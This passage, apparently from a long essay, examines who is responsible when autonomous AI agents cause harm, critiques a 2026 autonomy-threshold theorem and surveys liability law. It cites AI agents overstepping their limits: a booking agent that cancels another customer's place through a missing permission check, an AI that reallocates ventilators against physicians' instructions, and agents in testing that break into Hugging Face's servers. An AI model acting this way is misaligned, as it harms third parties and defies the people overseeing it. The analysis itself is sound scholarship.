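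How many cases this covers depends on how much the operator must be able to foresee, and negligence law faces much the same problem. The drunk driver is at fault without knowing whom they will hit. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, mentions an incident in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Amazon's engineers could hardly have predicted those words, but they could have foreseen that an assistant might give a child dangerous advice. But if it were enough to foresee that a machine might do some harm, every operator would be at fault for any harm their machine did. A reasonable test is whether the foreseeable danger was specific enough to tell a careful person what to do differently. Anyone who asks an agent to move them up a queue, for example, can foresee that it might interfere with the people ahead, and can tell it not to.

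The best objection to this reply comes from Kiener's own earlier paper, *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022). He argues that taking a risk is not a fault if the person was justified in taking it or had a good excuse for not knowing about it. He cites Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The lorry driver chose to drive knowing, as everyone does, that driving sometimes kills people, but unlike the drunk driver, he had good reason to drive and did it carefully. An operator who tests an agent, restricts its permissions and uses it for something worthwhile resembles the lorry driver. The earlier choice is therefore not a fault in careful deployments, the only ones where Königs sees room for a gap.

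Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, make a similar division and conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm is blameless, or the blame is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. Their model for good control is guidance control, roughly the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. A machine has only causal control over its behaviour, but that control should be close enough to guidance control to keep the risk acceptable.

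If Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right, there is a case for keeping some agents out of use, but it rests on risk, as Mitchell and colleagues' case for a cap does, rather than on whether anyone is to blame. The main difficulty is deciding how much risk is acceptable, and for whom. Their denial of the gap is partly a matter of wording, since the harms they call blameless include many that Matthias would put in his gap. The substantive disagreement is over whether it still makes sense to want someone to blame for those harms.

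### Whether people can decide who is responsible

Johnson (2014) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that a responsibility gap would result from human choices. She objects that Matthias and Sparrow treat technology as if it developed by its own logic, when funders, manufacturers, regulators and the public all influence what engineers build. She cites a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense, which suggested that military research would focus less on independent robots and more on robots that support human decisions. Many firms have since made the opposite choice and released agents that work with little supervision.

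Johnson's more important point is that a responsibility gap would require two separate decisions. People would first have to deploy machines that nobody can understand or control, and then accept that nobody is responsible for what those machines do. They could refuse the second even after making the first, for example by expecting manufacturers to account for their robots, or each contributor to account for their own part. Johnson favours keeping humans responsible because it puts pressure on developers to make their products safe.

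The objection is that people cannot make someone blameworthy just by agreeing to treat them that way. Oimann and Tollon consider a case in which most people start holding young children morally responsible. It would be absurd to conclude that the children had become responsible, and popular agreement does not make a careful engineer guilty either. Johnson largely escapes this objection because she is concerned with accountability in Bovens's sense, and social rules can determine who owes whom an account. Her argument therefore works against the third premise, that only reducing autonomy can repair the problem, but it does little to show that someone is always at fault.

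Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates a gap at all. As Oimann and Tollon explain, he follows Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that practices such as resentment and gratitude come first, and that to be responsible is to be a proper target of them. Most philosophers had assumed the reverse, that people must first be responsible, by having certain abilities, before it is right to hold them responsible. Tigard adds that these practices are varied and adaptable. People resent one another, but they also ask for reasons and hold one another to account, and AI may complicate these practices without leaving a gap in them.

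This view faces a difficulty because a practice can be mistaken, as the example of the children shows. Philosophers in Strawson's tradition usually reply that a response must also be fitting. That leaves open whether it is fitting to resent a careful operator for something she could not have foreseen, and the adaptability of human practices does not settle the question. Tigard's approach is more persuasive about other responses, such as asking the operator what happened.

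### Taking responsibility without fault

Some philosophers accept that nobody may be at fault and ask whether someone can take responsibility anyway. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Kiener replies that if the commander is not at fault, agreeing to be blamed does not make blame appropriate, just as people do not become hateful by declaring that they are. If she is at fault, the agreement adds nothing because she was already to blame.

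However, Kiener thinks people can take on answerability, and that doing so may bring further obligations, such as apologising and taking precautions against a repetition. He compares this to making a promise, which creates a new obligation and gives someone else the power to release the promiser from it. A developer or operator who took on answerability would give the victim a similar power, even after the harm had happened. Only people involved in developing or using the system can do this, because a stranger who claimed responsibility could not explain much and might insult the victim.

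Kiener acknowledges that his proposal may leave much of the gap open. It covers answerability but not blame, and it usually depends on volunteers. A firm that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to volunteer. He thinks there may be a duty to step forward when the harm is severe and nobody else can meaningfully do so. He also suggests making answerability a condition of certain positions, which would be more dependable. But an operator would then be answerable because a rule required it, and the act of will would be the decision to accept the job.

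In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they fulfilled that duty and never volunteered to answer. A careful lorry driver who runs over a child owes the parents an answer, though it may be little more than that he did his best and failed. With AI, many people may be in this position. In one example, Carol's software speeds a car up when it detects a gap in the fog, and the car skids because Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. Kiener holds that both must answer for the skid, though neither is at fault. He concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

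This differs from the usual view of answerability. The philosopher David Shoemaker says people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which would exclude the lorry driver. Kiener admits he has no conclusive argument against this view. In practice, a victim who receives partial explanations from a dozen contributors may also still not know what went wrong.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, places the duty more firmly on designers. Goetze argues that they must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm, because they are too closely connected with what they have made to treat its effects as none of their business. Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement. It explains why a good engineer would feel obliged to respond to an accident she could not have prevented. The connection is less clear for the maker of a general-purpose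 model, whose customers use it for many purposes the maker never chose, and for someone who wrote a small part of a large system. Like Kiener, Goetze offers a reason for somebody to respond to the harm but does not show that anybody was at fault.

### Many hands

Some harms have no obvious culprit because too many people contributed to them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, when writing about government officials. Sometimes one person is at fault but is hard to identify. In other cases each person is only slightly at fault, or not at all, although together they have done something seriously wrong.

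In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Its software contained errors, and its designers had left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had. Hospital staff had grown used to obscure error messages and continued treatment despite them. The machine did not learn or set its own goals, and a human operator started each treatment, so a cap on autonomy would not have excluded it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies can also produce gaps in blame without any learning machine.

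The gap arises when labour, and especially knowledge, is divided among many people. Suppose that one employee of a booking company knows that the software does not check who is cancelling a place. A colleague knows that customers have begun to use AI agents, and a third has read that agents look for loopholes. None of them knows enough to foresee the harm, but the company could have foreseen it by combining what they know. An agent's autonomy can make such cases harder to resolve, especially when the model, the agent software and the website come from different firms. But a large office can have a serious problem of many hands without using any AI, and the problem does not arise when one hobbyist builds and runs a highly autonomous agent alone.

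One solution is to blame the organisation itself. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose a committee of three will release an agent only if both the testing and the monitoring are adequate. Ana approves of both, Ben only of the testing and Cleo only of the monitoring. If they vote on each question separately, both pass two to one and the committee releases the agent, even though Ben and Cleo each think the agent is not ready. The decision is the committee's, and so is the fault if it decided by a bad method.

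A company is a better target for blame than present-day machines, at least if blame is partly a demand to do better, because it has people who can consider a complaint, give the company's reasons and change its procedures. This is a reply to the objection that if machines cannot be blamed because they cannot suffer, as Sparrow argues, then companies cannot be blamed either. Blaming the company could let careless managers hide behind it, so its fault should be in addition to theirs. List took the parallel between groups and AI further in 2021. His suggestion would put a conditional limit on autonomy rather than a ceiling, since regulators would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has arranged to take on the liability.

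### Who was at fault at the gym

None of these writers discusses Andrew's case, but it is possible to apply their views to it.

| View | Who is at fault | For what | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody for the cancellation, perhaps a developer | Failing to warn users | Evidence that Andrew could predict and control the act |
| Sparrow | Andrew, as with artillery | Sending out an unpredictable agent | An agent that truly chose for itself |
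| Earlier choice | Andrew, slightly | Asking to move up without ruling out harm to others | Reasonable precautions |
| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | The firms that made the software, if anyone | Creating an unacceptable risk | Evidence that the risk was acceptable |
| Johnson | Whoever failed to meet shared expectations | Their own contribution | Different expectations |
| Tigard | Whoever it is fitting to resent, probably Andrew | Disregard for the other customer | Evidence that he had shown due regard |
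| Kiener | Possibly nobody, but those involved can answer | Their part in the harm | Having no part in it |
| Goetze | Possibly nobody, but the designers must respond | What they made | Not having designed it |
| Group fault | The booking company | Leaving out a basic check | A check that the agent evaded in a new way |

The booking company seems most at fault. A missing permission check is a familiar kind of mistake, and a malicious customer could have exploited it without any AI. Andrew is also at fault, though less so, because he wanted to get ahead of other people and did not tell the agent to leave their bookings alone. Someone was therefore at fault for this harm even though the agent acted autonomously, and even if nobody predicted what it would do.

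### Harms that remain without fault

A few changes to the story would remove the fault. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to arrange appointments because it gets patients treated sooner. The staff have tested it thoroughly, the booking system checks every permission, and the agent cannot cancel anything without approval. The agent then combines two permitted actions in a way nobody has seen before, and a patient loses a place on the list for surgery. The hospital should explain what happened and put it right, but it is hard to say what anyone should have done differently. Once the hospital publishes the incident, another hospital that makes no changes will be at fault if the same thing happens there.

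People can also foresee a risk and be right to accept it. One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A healthy patient who receives a frightening diagnosis is harmed, but the designers were not wrong to make that choice, as long as they stated the system's limitations clearly.

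At any degree of autonomy, an agent can cause harm that is no one's fault. Matthias's first example of a loss without a culprit is a Mars vehicle that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Greater autonomy may make such harm more common, but the less predictable an agent is, the stronger the reason someone needs to release it and the more precautions they should take. A person who releases a very unpredictable agent is therefore more likely to be at fault. No one is at fault when careful people were justified in deploying an agent and could not foresee the harm, or could foresee it only as a small risk worth taking.

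## A theorem that claims a numerical limit on autonomy

Blameless harm is possible at any degree of autonomy, so it does not show where a ceiling should be. *The Accountability Horizon*, a 2026 paper by Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga, models groups in which people and AI agents work together, and calculates a degree of autonomy above which nobody can acceptably divide the responsibility for certain outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is about 0.667 when the smallest relevant group has three members. If the theorem were right, it would give the second premise of the argument from accountability a mathematical basis. But its proof contains a serious error, and even a correct version would give a ceiling much weaker support than it seems to.

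### Measuring autonomy

Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent on four kinds of autonomy, but only two affect the limit. Executive autonomy is the share of an agent's actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how little the supervisor's beliefs reveal about the agent's. It is 0 if someone could work out all of the agent's beliefs from the supervisor's, and 1 if the supervisor's beliefs gave no clue.

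The theorem uses the product of the two scores. An agent with an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.5 scores 0.4. If either score is 0, so is the product. For example, an agent that knows far more than its supervisor still scores 0 if it only ever does what the supervisor would approve.

The product is closer to a measure of unpredictability than of supervision. An agent that works all night without anyone reviewing its actions can still score 0 if its supervisor would have approved each of them. The score also does not depend on whether the agent has an owner. The product leaves out two kinds of autonomy: how far an agent's goals differ from its supervisor's and how often it contacts others unprompted. An agent whose goals are the opposite of its supervisor's therefore faces the same limit as one that shares the supervisor's goals.

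The theorem applies only to feedback loops with at least one human and one AI agent. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a diagnostic model passes its findings to a second model, which recommends a treatment. A physician reviews the recommendation and sends updates back to the diagnostic model. Each of the three reacts to the others, so none can work out the result from their own part alone. The theorem concerns outcomes that only the members of such a loop can affect.

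### The four axioms

Tibebu and Shemtaga then state four axioms, conditions they think any acceptable division of responsibility must meet. A division gives each person or AI agent a share between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | Requirement | A division that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those whose actions affected the probability of an outcome have a share | A manager has a share of 0.4 for trades she could not influence |
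| Foreseeability Bound | Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome when they acted | A trader who could foresee a loss with a probability of 0.3 has a share of 0.5 |
| Non-Vacuity | At least one share reaches a fixed minimum | A hundred people have 0.01 each, when the minimum is 0.05 |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 | Two people have 0.3 each, and nobody has the other 0.4 |

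The Foreseeability Bound is the most unusual of these axioms. Many philosophers and courts hold that people are not to blame for what they could not have foreseen. The axiom goes further and limits how much responsibility a person can bear to the probability of harm they could foresee, so someone who could foresee a 10 per cent chance of harm can bear at most a tenth of the responsibility for it.

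### Deriving the threshold

Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop that contains both humans and AI agents. Let *a* be the autonomy score of the least autonomous AI agent in any such loop. The proof is as follows.

1. Only members of the loop can affect the outcome, so by Attributability only they can have a share.
2. No member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*.
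3. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can be larger than 1 − *a*, so all the shares together can be at most *n*(1 − *a*).
4. By Completeness, the shares must add up to 1, so *n*(1 − *a*) must be at least 1.
5. Therefore *a* can be at most 1 − 1/*n*.

This derivation does not use Non-Vacuity. It depends mostly on the second step, which is based on the idea that other members cannot predict an agent well when it acts on private beliefs and in ways its supervisor would not approve. The AI agents face the same difficulty as the humans, because each must predict how the rest of the loop will respond to it.

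Tibebu and Shemtaga illustrate the result with an imaginary trading firm that has ten human traders and compliance officers and eight trading agents. The smallest loop has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. The firm starts just below it, at 0.621, and they then raise the autonomy of all the agents together. At 0.70, each member of the loop can have a share of at most 0.30, so the three shares add up to at most 0.90, and at least 0.10 of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

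| Autonomy | Largest possible total of the three shares | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 1.137 | 0 |
| 0.667 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 0.940 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

Nobody has yet measured these scores in a real firm. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating executive autonomy from records of what supervisors approved, and epistemic autonomy by comparing the predictions of agents and humans. The estimates would have to be very accurate, because the imaginary firm starts only 0.046 below the threshold and an error of 0.03 in each of the two scores could wrongly place it above.

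They also tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated groups of five humans and five AI agents, with random autonomy scores for the agents and random connections between members. Some responsibility was left over in every group above the threshold and in none below it. This was inevitable because they calculated the leftover responsibility as 1 − *n*(1 − *a*), which is positive exactly when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. Tibebu and Shemtaga state that the experiments check only whether the model is internally consistent, and that testing whether it fits real systems would require data from agents in use.

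### The error in the proof

The second step of the proof is false. Suppose the loop in the trading firm can end in only two ways, with a loss or without one. At an autonomy of 0.70, no member should be able to give either outcome a probability above 0.30. But one of the two must happen, so each member's two probabilities add up to 1, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more.

Applying the limit only to the loss does not remove the contradiction. The second step covers any outcome whose probability nobody outside the loop can affect, and if outsiders cannot change the probability of a loss, they cannot change the probability of avoiding one either. With two outcomes, the contradiction arises everywhere the theorem is supposed to apply. A loop has at least two members, so the threshold is never below 0.5, and above the threshold the second step would require both probabilities to be less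 than 0.5, even though they must add up to 1.

With more outcomes, the contradiction can disappear. Four equally likely outcomes have a probability of 0.25 each, which is within the limit of 0.30. But the analyst who builds the model decides how finely to divide the outcomes. Counting "no loss" as three outcomes instead of one should not change whether anyone can be responsible for a loss.

The proof mistakenly treats someone who lacks information as if they would always guess wrong. If 70 per cent of an agent's behaviour is hidden from a trader, the proof in effect gives the trader no chance of predicting the hidden part. Yet a person who knows nothing about a coin still guesses about half of its tosses correctly, and a trader who has no idea what the agents are planning can be 95 per cent sure that the market won't crash today, simply because crashes are rare. The appendix to *The Accountability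 Horizon* does not cover the two-outcome case. Its proof of a simpler result about pairs of agents includes a term for how common an outcome is in general, but the limit in the main proof omits this term.

A small example shows that the theorem itself fails, not just this proof of it. Suppose a loop of one human and two AI agents has an autonomy of 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.667. Chance mostly determines which of two outcomes occurs, and each member's action shifts their probabilities only slightly, say from 0.50 each to 0.52 and 0.48. Each member can then have a third of the responsibility for whichever outcome occurs. Each of them affected it, no share is larger than the member's foresight, and the shares add up to 1. This division meets all four axioms, provided the minimum share that Non-Vacuity requires is no more than a third.

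Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. They construct one by giving each member a share in proportion to their foresight, which works only if the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. They infer that it does from a legal test of causation that defines a cause as a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. But that test identifies who caused the harm and doesn't measure how likely the harm could have seemed to anyone beforehand.

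For rare harms the assumption is false. If each of the three members can foresee a crash with a probability of 0.01, their shares of responsibility can total at most 0.03, however obedient the AI agents are. The same problem arises without AI. A drunk driver may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting somebody on the way home. Under the Foreseeability Bound, the driver could bear at most a thousandth of the responsibility for a pedestrian's death, and nobody else could plausibly bear the rest. The threshold of 1 − 1/*n* therefore does not separate cases where the axioms conflict from cases where they are compatible. They conflict over most serious accidents even without AI, and can be compatible for more ordinary outcomes even when agents are highly autonomous.

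The first step, which excludes everyone outside the loop, has another problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that outsiders cannot affect the outcome because they cannot change the rules by which the members respond to one another, but outsiders can still affect it by changing what the members respond to. In the trading firm, fifteen of the eighteen participants are outside any given loop of three, and the network is densely connected. A compliance officer outside the loop might send in an instruction that changes the result, and could then have some of the 0.10 that the theorem leaves unassigned. The example also omits whoever built the agents and whoever decided to use them, although fault often lies in those earlier choices.

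### What a sound version would show

Even with a better proof, perhaps one that adds assumptions, the threshold would still be a poor guide to how much autonomy agents should have.

The axioms allow AI agents to have shares of responsibility. In the hospital example, the autonomy score is 0.175, so the physician can have a share of at most 0.825, and the two AI models must have the rest. Tibebu and Shemtaga count this hospital as safely below the threshold. But the argument from accountability requires a human or a firm to answer for serious harm, and a patient gains nothing from a diagnostic model's share. If only humans could have shares, the theorem would forbid almost every agent that works in a loop with one human, because the human's share could not reach 1 at any autonomy above zero. With two humans, the limit would be 0.5.

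The threshold also rises with group size, from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. This is odd because the problem of many hands suggests that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people contribute. The threshold rises because each extra member may have another share of up to 1 − *a*, which makes it easier for the shares to add up to 1. A firm could therefore justify giving its agents more autonomy by passing every decision through seven more employees, even if none of them understood it. Non-Vacuity could limit this. If somebody had to have a share of at least 0.2, the threshold could not rise above 0.8 however large the loop was. But Tibebu and Shemtaga leave the minimum share to whoever sets the rules, and give no method for choosing it.

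A firm could also bring its agents below the threshold by adding a simple, obedient program to one of the loops, because the calculation uses the least autonomous agent's score. The other agents could stay as autonomous as before.

Removing people would also put a system outside the theorem, which applies only when there is a loop that includes a human. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that without such a loop, responsibility can always be divided, however autonomous the agents are. Their example is a government office where AI systems draft policies and summarise public comments, and officials review everything before acting but send nothing back during the same decision. That arrangement may well be safe for accountability. But an agent that nobody reviews is also outside any such loop, and so is an ownerless agent that trades from its own bank account. An injured person is most likely to find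 nobody accountable in these cases.

The theorem does not apply even to the case that introduces the problem. *The Accountability Horizon* opens with an AI system that reallocates ventilators against the physicians' instructions, after which a patient dies. In the worked hospital example, the AI agent that allocates resources has the highest executive autonomy of the three, at 0.80. But it exchanges information only with another AI agent, so the calculation does not include its score.

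Two of the axioms are also open to dispute. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the Foreseeability Bound by citing the idea that damages should depend on how likely it is that the defendant caused the harm. That likelihood is a judgement about causation, made after the event. The drunk driver certainly caused the pedestrian's death, even though the death was unlikely when the journey began. A court that finds someone negligent does not usually reduce the damages because the accident was improbable. The Foreseeability Bound does not hold at all under strict liability.

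Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that one person can have more only if another has less. This is reasonable for compensation, because the victim's loss is a limited sum, but less so for blame. If two arsonists separately set fire to a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, each is fully to blame for its destruction. Similarly, a developer and an operator can each owe the victim a full explanation of what they did.

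### Earlier theorems about groups

Tibebu and Shemtaga say that, to their knowledge, their theorem is the first impossibility result in AI governance. Other researchers had already proved that groups can produce outcomes for which no individual is responsible, but their proofs did not include a measure of autonomy.

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees study groups of people with no AI involved. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they acted freely, helped to cause it and could have done something less likely to contribute to it. Suppose two friends forget to agree on a meeting place, and each has to guess between two equally likely ones. If they guess differently, neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had a better option. The drunk driver is responsible under this account because they could have chosen not to drive.

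Braham and van Hees's theorem concerns rules for making decisions together. Suppose the rules guarantee that every feature of every outcome has somebody responsible for it, and that everyone responsible is responsible for the same features. They prove that one person must then have a dictator's power to force any outcome. They prefer to accept that different people are responsible for different features. That seems right for the gym booking, where Andrew could answer for the goal he set and the booking company for the missing check. It also avoids the need for shares that add up to 1, because each feature only needs at least one responsible person.

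Citing the growing role of AI agents in important decisions, Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count someone as responsible for an outcome if that person could, at some point, have made sure it did not happen. In one example, a missile launch requires an order from the president and two officers turning their keys at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because any one of them could have prevented it. But if the president gives the order and one officer does not turn a key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because no single person could have guaranteed a launch.

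Naumov and Tao prove that, for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far, no such gaps exist if and only if, however events unfold, somebody at some point has the power to settle the matter either way. A university dean who can decide a question personally or refer it to a committee has this power, and so remains responsible even if the committee decides. An operator who can either make a decision or hand it to an AI agent is in a similar position, and the theorem doesn't limit how autonomous the agent may be once it has the decision. The theorem also allows an AI agent to be the one with this power, so if a human must be responsible, a human would have to hold it.

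Naumov and Tao add that, when people lack information, a responsible person must also have known how to prevent the outcome. Someone who draws the short straw could have drawn the other one, but did not know which it was. An operator who cannot predict what an agent will do usually still knows that not running it would reliably prevent it from causing harm. Responsibility in this sense is easy to establish, but it covers careful operators as well as reckless ones, so it supports a demand for an explanation better than it supports blame.

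These theorems treat responsibility as something a person either has or lacks. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) offers several ways to measure how much causal responsibility an agent has. Researchers can therefore quantify responsibility without tying it to foresight the way the Foreseeability Bound does.

### Alternatives to lowering autonomy

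Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that audits, explanations and other forms of transparency cannot repair the gap unless autonomy falls. This is partly a matter of definition, so it supports the third premise, that nothing but less autonomy will help, less strongly than it seems to. They count a tool that shows supervisors what an agent believes as a reduction in autonomy, because it lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy. An agent with a more readable log could therefore fall below the threshold while acting exactly as it did before.

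The paper also describes what it calls a trilemma, in which an organisation can have at most two of the following: agents with autonomy above the threshold, shares of responsibility that reflect causation and foresight, and a full division of responsibility. The organisation can therefore lower the agents' autonomy, or keep it and give up one of the other two.

One option is to leave some responsibility unassigned. If an organisation requires the shares to add up to only 0.9, the threshold for a loop of three rises from 0.667 to 0.70, and the more autonomous version of the trading firm is just within it. Tibebu and Shemtaga regard unassigned responsibility as a failure of governance. A victim might not notice it, depending on what the shares are for, because an insurer could still pay the whole loss.

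Another option is to name a human overseer and give that person a share even if they could neither influence nor foresee the outcome. This would be an unfair way to assign blame, but it makes more sense for compensation, especially if a firm volunteers for the role and earns money from the agents. The theorem therefore sets what Tibebu and Shemtaga call "a formal ceiling on deployable autonomy" only for organisations that insist on all four axioms.

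Tibebu and Shemtaga think the most promising solution is to assign responsibility to coalitions, or groups of members, instead of dividing all of it among individuals. Mathematicians already have tools for this, such as the Shapley value, which measures what each player adds to the groups they could join. Tibebu and Shemtaga leave the details to a later paper. They add that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, an idea they connect with African Ubuntu ethics and Confucian ethics. Braham and van Hees also accept that gaps may close if groups can be responsible, but they do not pursue the idea.

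Companies show that group responsibility can work, but a company has an address, assets and people who can speak for it. A coalition of one trader and two AI agents has none of these. If the coalition causes a loss, a court needs a rule for deciding which person or firm is responsible.

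## Making developers and operators liable for what agents do

Courts already have several rules for deciding who must pay for harm, and some of them do not require anyone to be at fault. These rules are the simplest reply to the third premise, that only reducing agents' autonomy can ensure that someone is accountable. If a statute makes a hospital pay whenever its agent injures a patient, the hospital is liable however autonomous the agent is, and the patient does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the injury.

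### Four rules for one lost operation

In the earlier hospital example, a well-tested booking agent combined two permitted actions in a new way, and a patient lost their place on the surgical list. Suppose the delay worsens the patient's condition, so they need a bigger operation and lose six months' pay. The hospital is the operator and a software firm is the developer. Which of them pays, if either does, depends on the rule the court applies.

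To prove negligence, the patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. California's negligence rule makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The patient would probably lose, because the hospital tested the agent, checked its permissions and required approval for cancellations.

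Unpredictability defeats negligence claims less often than one might expect, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole in Edinburgh under a tent surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went exploring, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords found for the boy because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, a firm that lets an agent delete customers' files and keeps no backups would struggle to argue that it isn't liable because it couldn't foresee how the agent would delete them. The hospital is in a better position because it had taken reasonable precautions against patients losing their places.

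Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised them. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable after a petrol station attendant it employed attacked a customer, even though a supervisor had told him to stop. If a human clerk had carelessly dropped the patient from the list, the hospital would have to pay. But the rule makes one person liable for another person's wrong, and an AI agent is not a person in law, so it cannot commit one. To extend the rule to agents, a court or legislature would have to decide what carelessness means for a machine. It could ask whether a clerk who did the same thing would have been careless. The hospital might well lose on that test, even though it could not have foreseen the mistake, because a competent clerk checks who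 will be displaced.

Strict liability traditionally covers activities such as keeping wild animals and blasting. If it covered booking agents, the patient would need to prove only that the agent caused the delay and that the delay caused the loss. A bizarre chain of events may still defeat a claim. In 1942 the Utah Supreme Court refused compensation to a mink farmer after nearby blasting frightened his animals into killing their young, because that is not the danger that makes blasting hazardous. A surprising decision by the agent, however, would not be enough to defeat a claim. The bigger obstacle is that courts have not generally applied strict liability to running software, so the patient would probably need a new statute.

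Product liability applies mainly to the maker. The patient must show that the software was defective, which in many countries means less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under that test, it does not matter whether the software firm was careful or foresaw the problem. Many US courts, however, ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. That test is close to negligence, so the firm can again argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

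| Rule | Likely payer | What the patient must prove besides the loss and its cause | Effect of unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Hospital or software firm | Lack of reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm | Can defeat the claim |
| Vicarious liability | Hospital | A wrong by someone working for it | No defence for an employer, but an agent cannot yet commit a wrong |
| Strict liability | Whoever the statute names | Nothing more | Very little |
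| Product liability | Software firm | A defect | Little, except where courts ask about foreseeable risks |

### The defence that the AI did it

Firms have already tried to avoid liability by blaming their AI systems. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission.

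The ruling in *Moffatt* does not bind other courts, and the case was easy. Misstating its owner's policy is one of the most predictable mistakes a chatbot can make, and the tribunal could rely on ordinary negligence because it found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. The case is good evidence that a firm cannot disclaim responsibility for its software, but it does not settle whether a firm that took reasonable care would be liable.

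California has since ruled out the same excuse by statute, in section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the definition of AI, which covers systems that vary in their level of autonomy, so the rule also applies to highly autonomous agents. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

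It is less powerful than that description suggests, because it removes one argument and creates no new claim. An injured person must still sue under some other rule, such as negligence, and prove every part of the claim. Krell's original text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), contained little more than the definition and the prohibition. The final version also lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and show that somebody else was partly at fault. The hospital could not argue in a Californian court that the agent had acted by itself, but if it showed that it had been careful and had no reason to expect what happened, the patient would still go without compensation.

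A defendant may not argue that the agent did it alone, but may argue, even on the same facts, that nobody could have foreseen an agent doing such a thing. The first argument, if courts accepted it, would protect careless defendants too, whereas the second helps only those who took reasonable care. Section 1714.46 thus comes close to Königs's view that autonomy does not excuse carelessness. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* rightly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

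Arguments about foresight are already common in AI cases. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued in a Florida lawsuit over a mass shooting that it could not have known about the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. That case involves a chatbot and a human criminal, but section 1714.46 would not stop an agent's developer from making a similar argument.

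The provision on other people's fault could matter just as much. Under a measure that California voters passed in 1986, each defendant in an injury case pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. A developer therefore owes less if it can shift part of the fault to an operator, a website or a hobbyist who modified the software. If that party is unknown or has no money, the victim does not receive that party's share.

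### The Hugging Face lawsuits

The first major test of these rules began in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was clearly both the developer and the operator of the agents, so the dispute is over what it owes and to whom.

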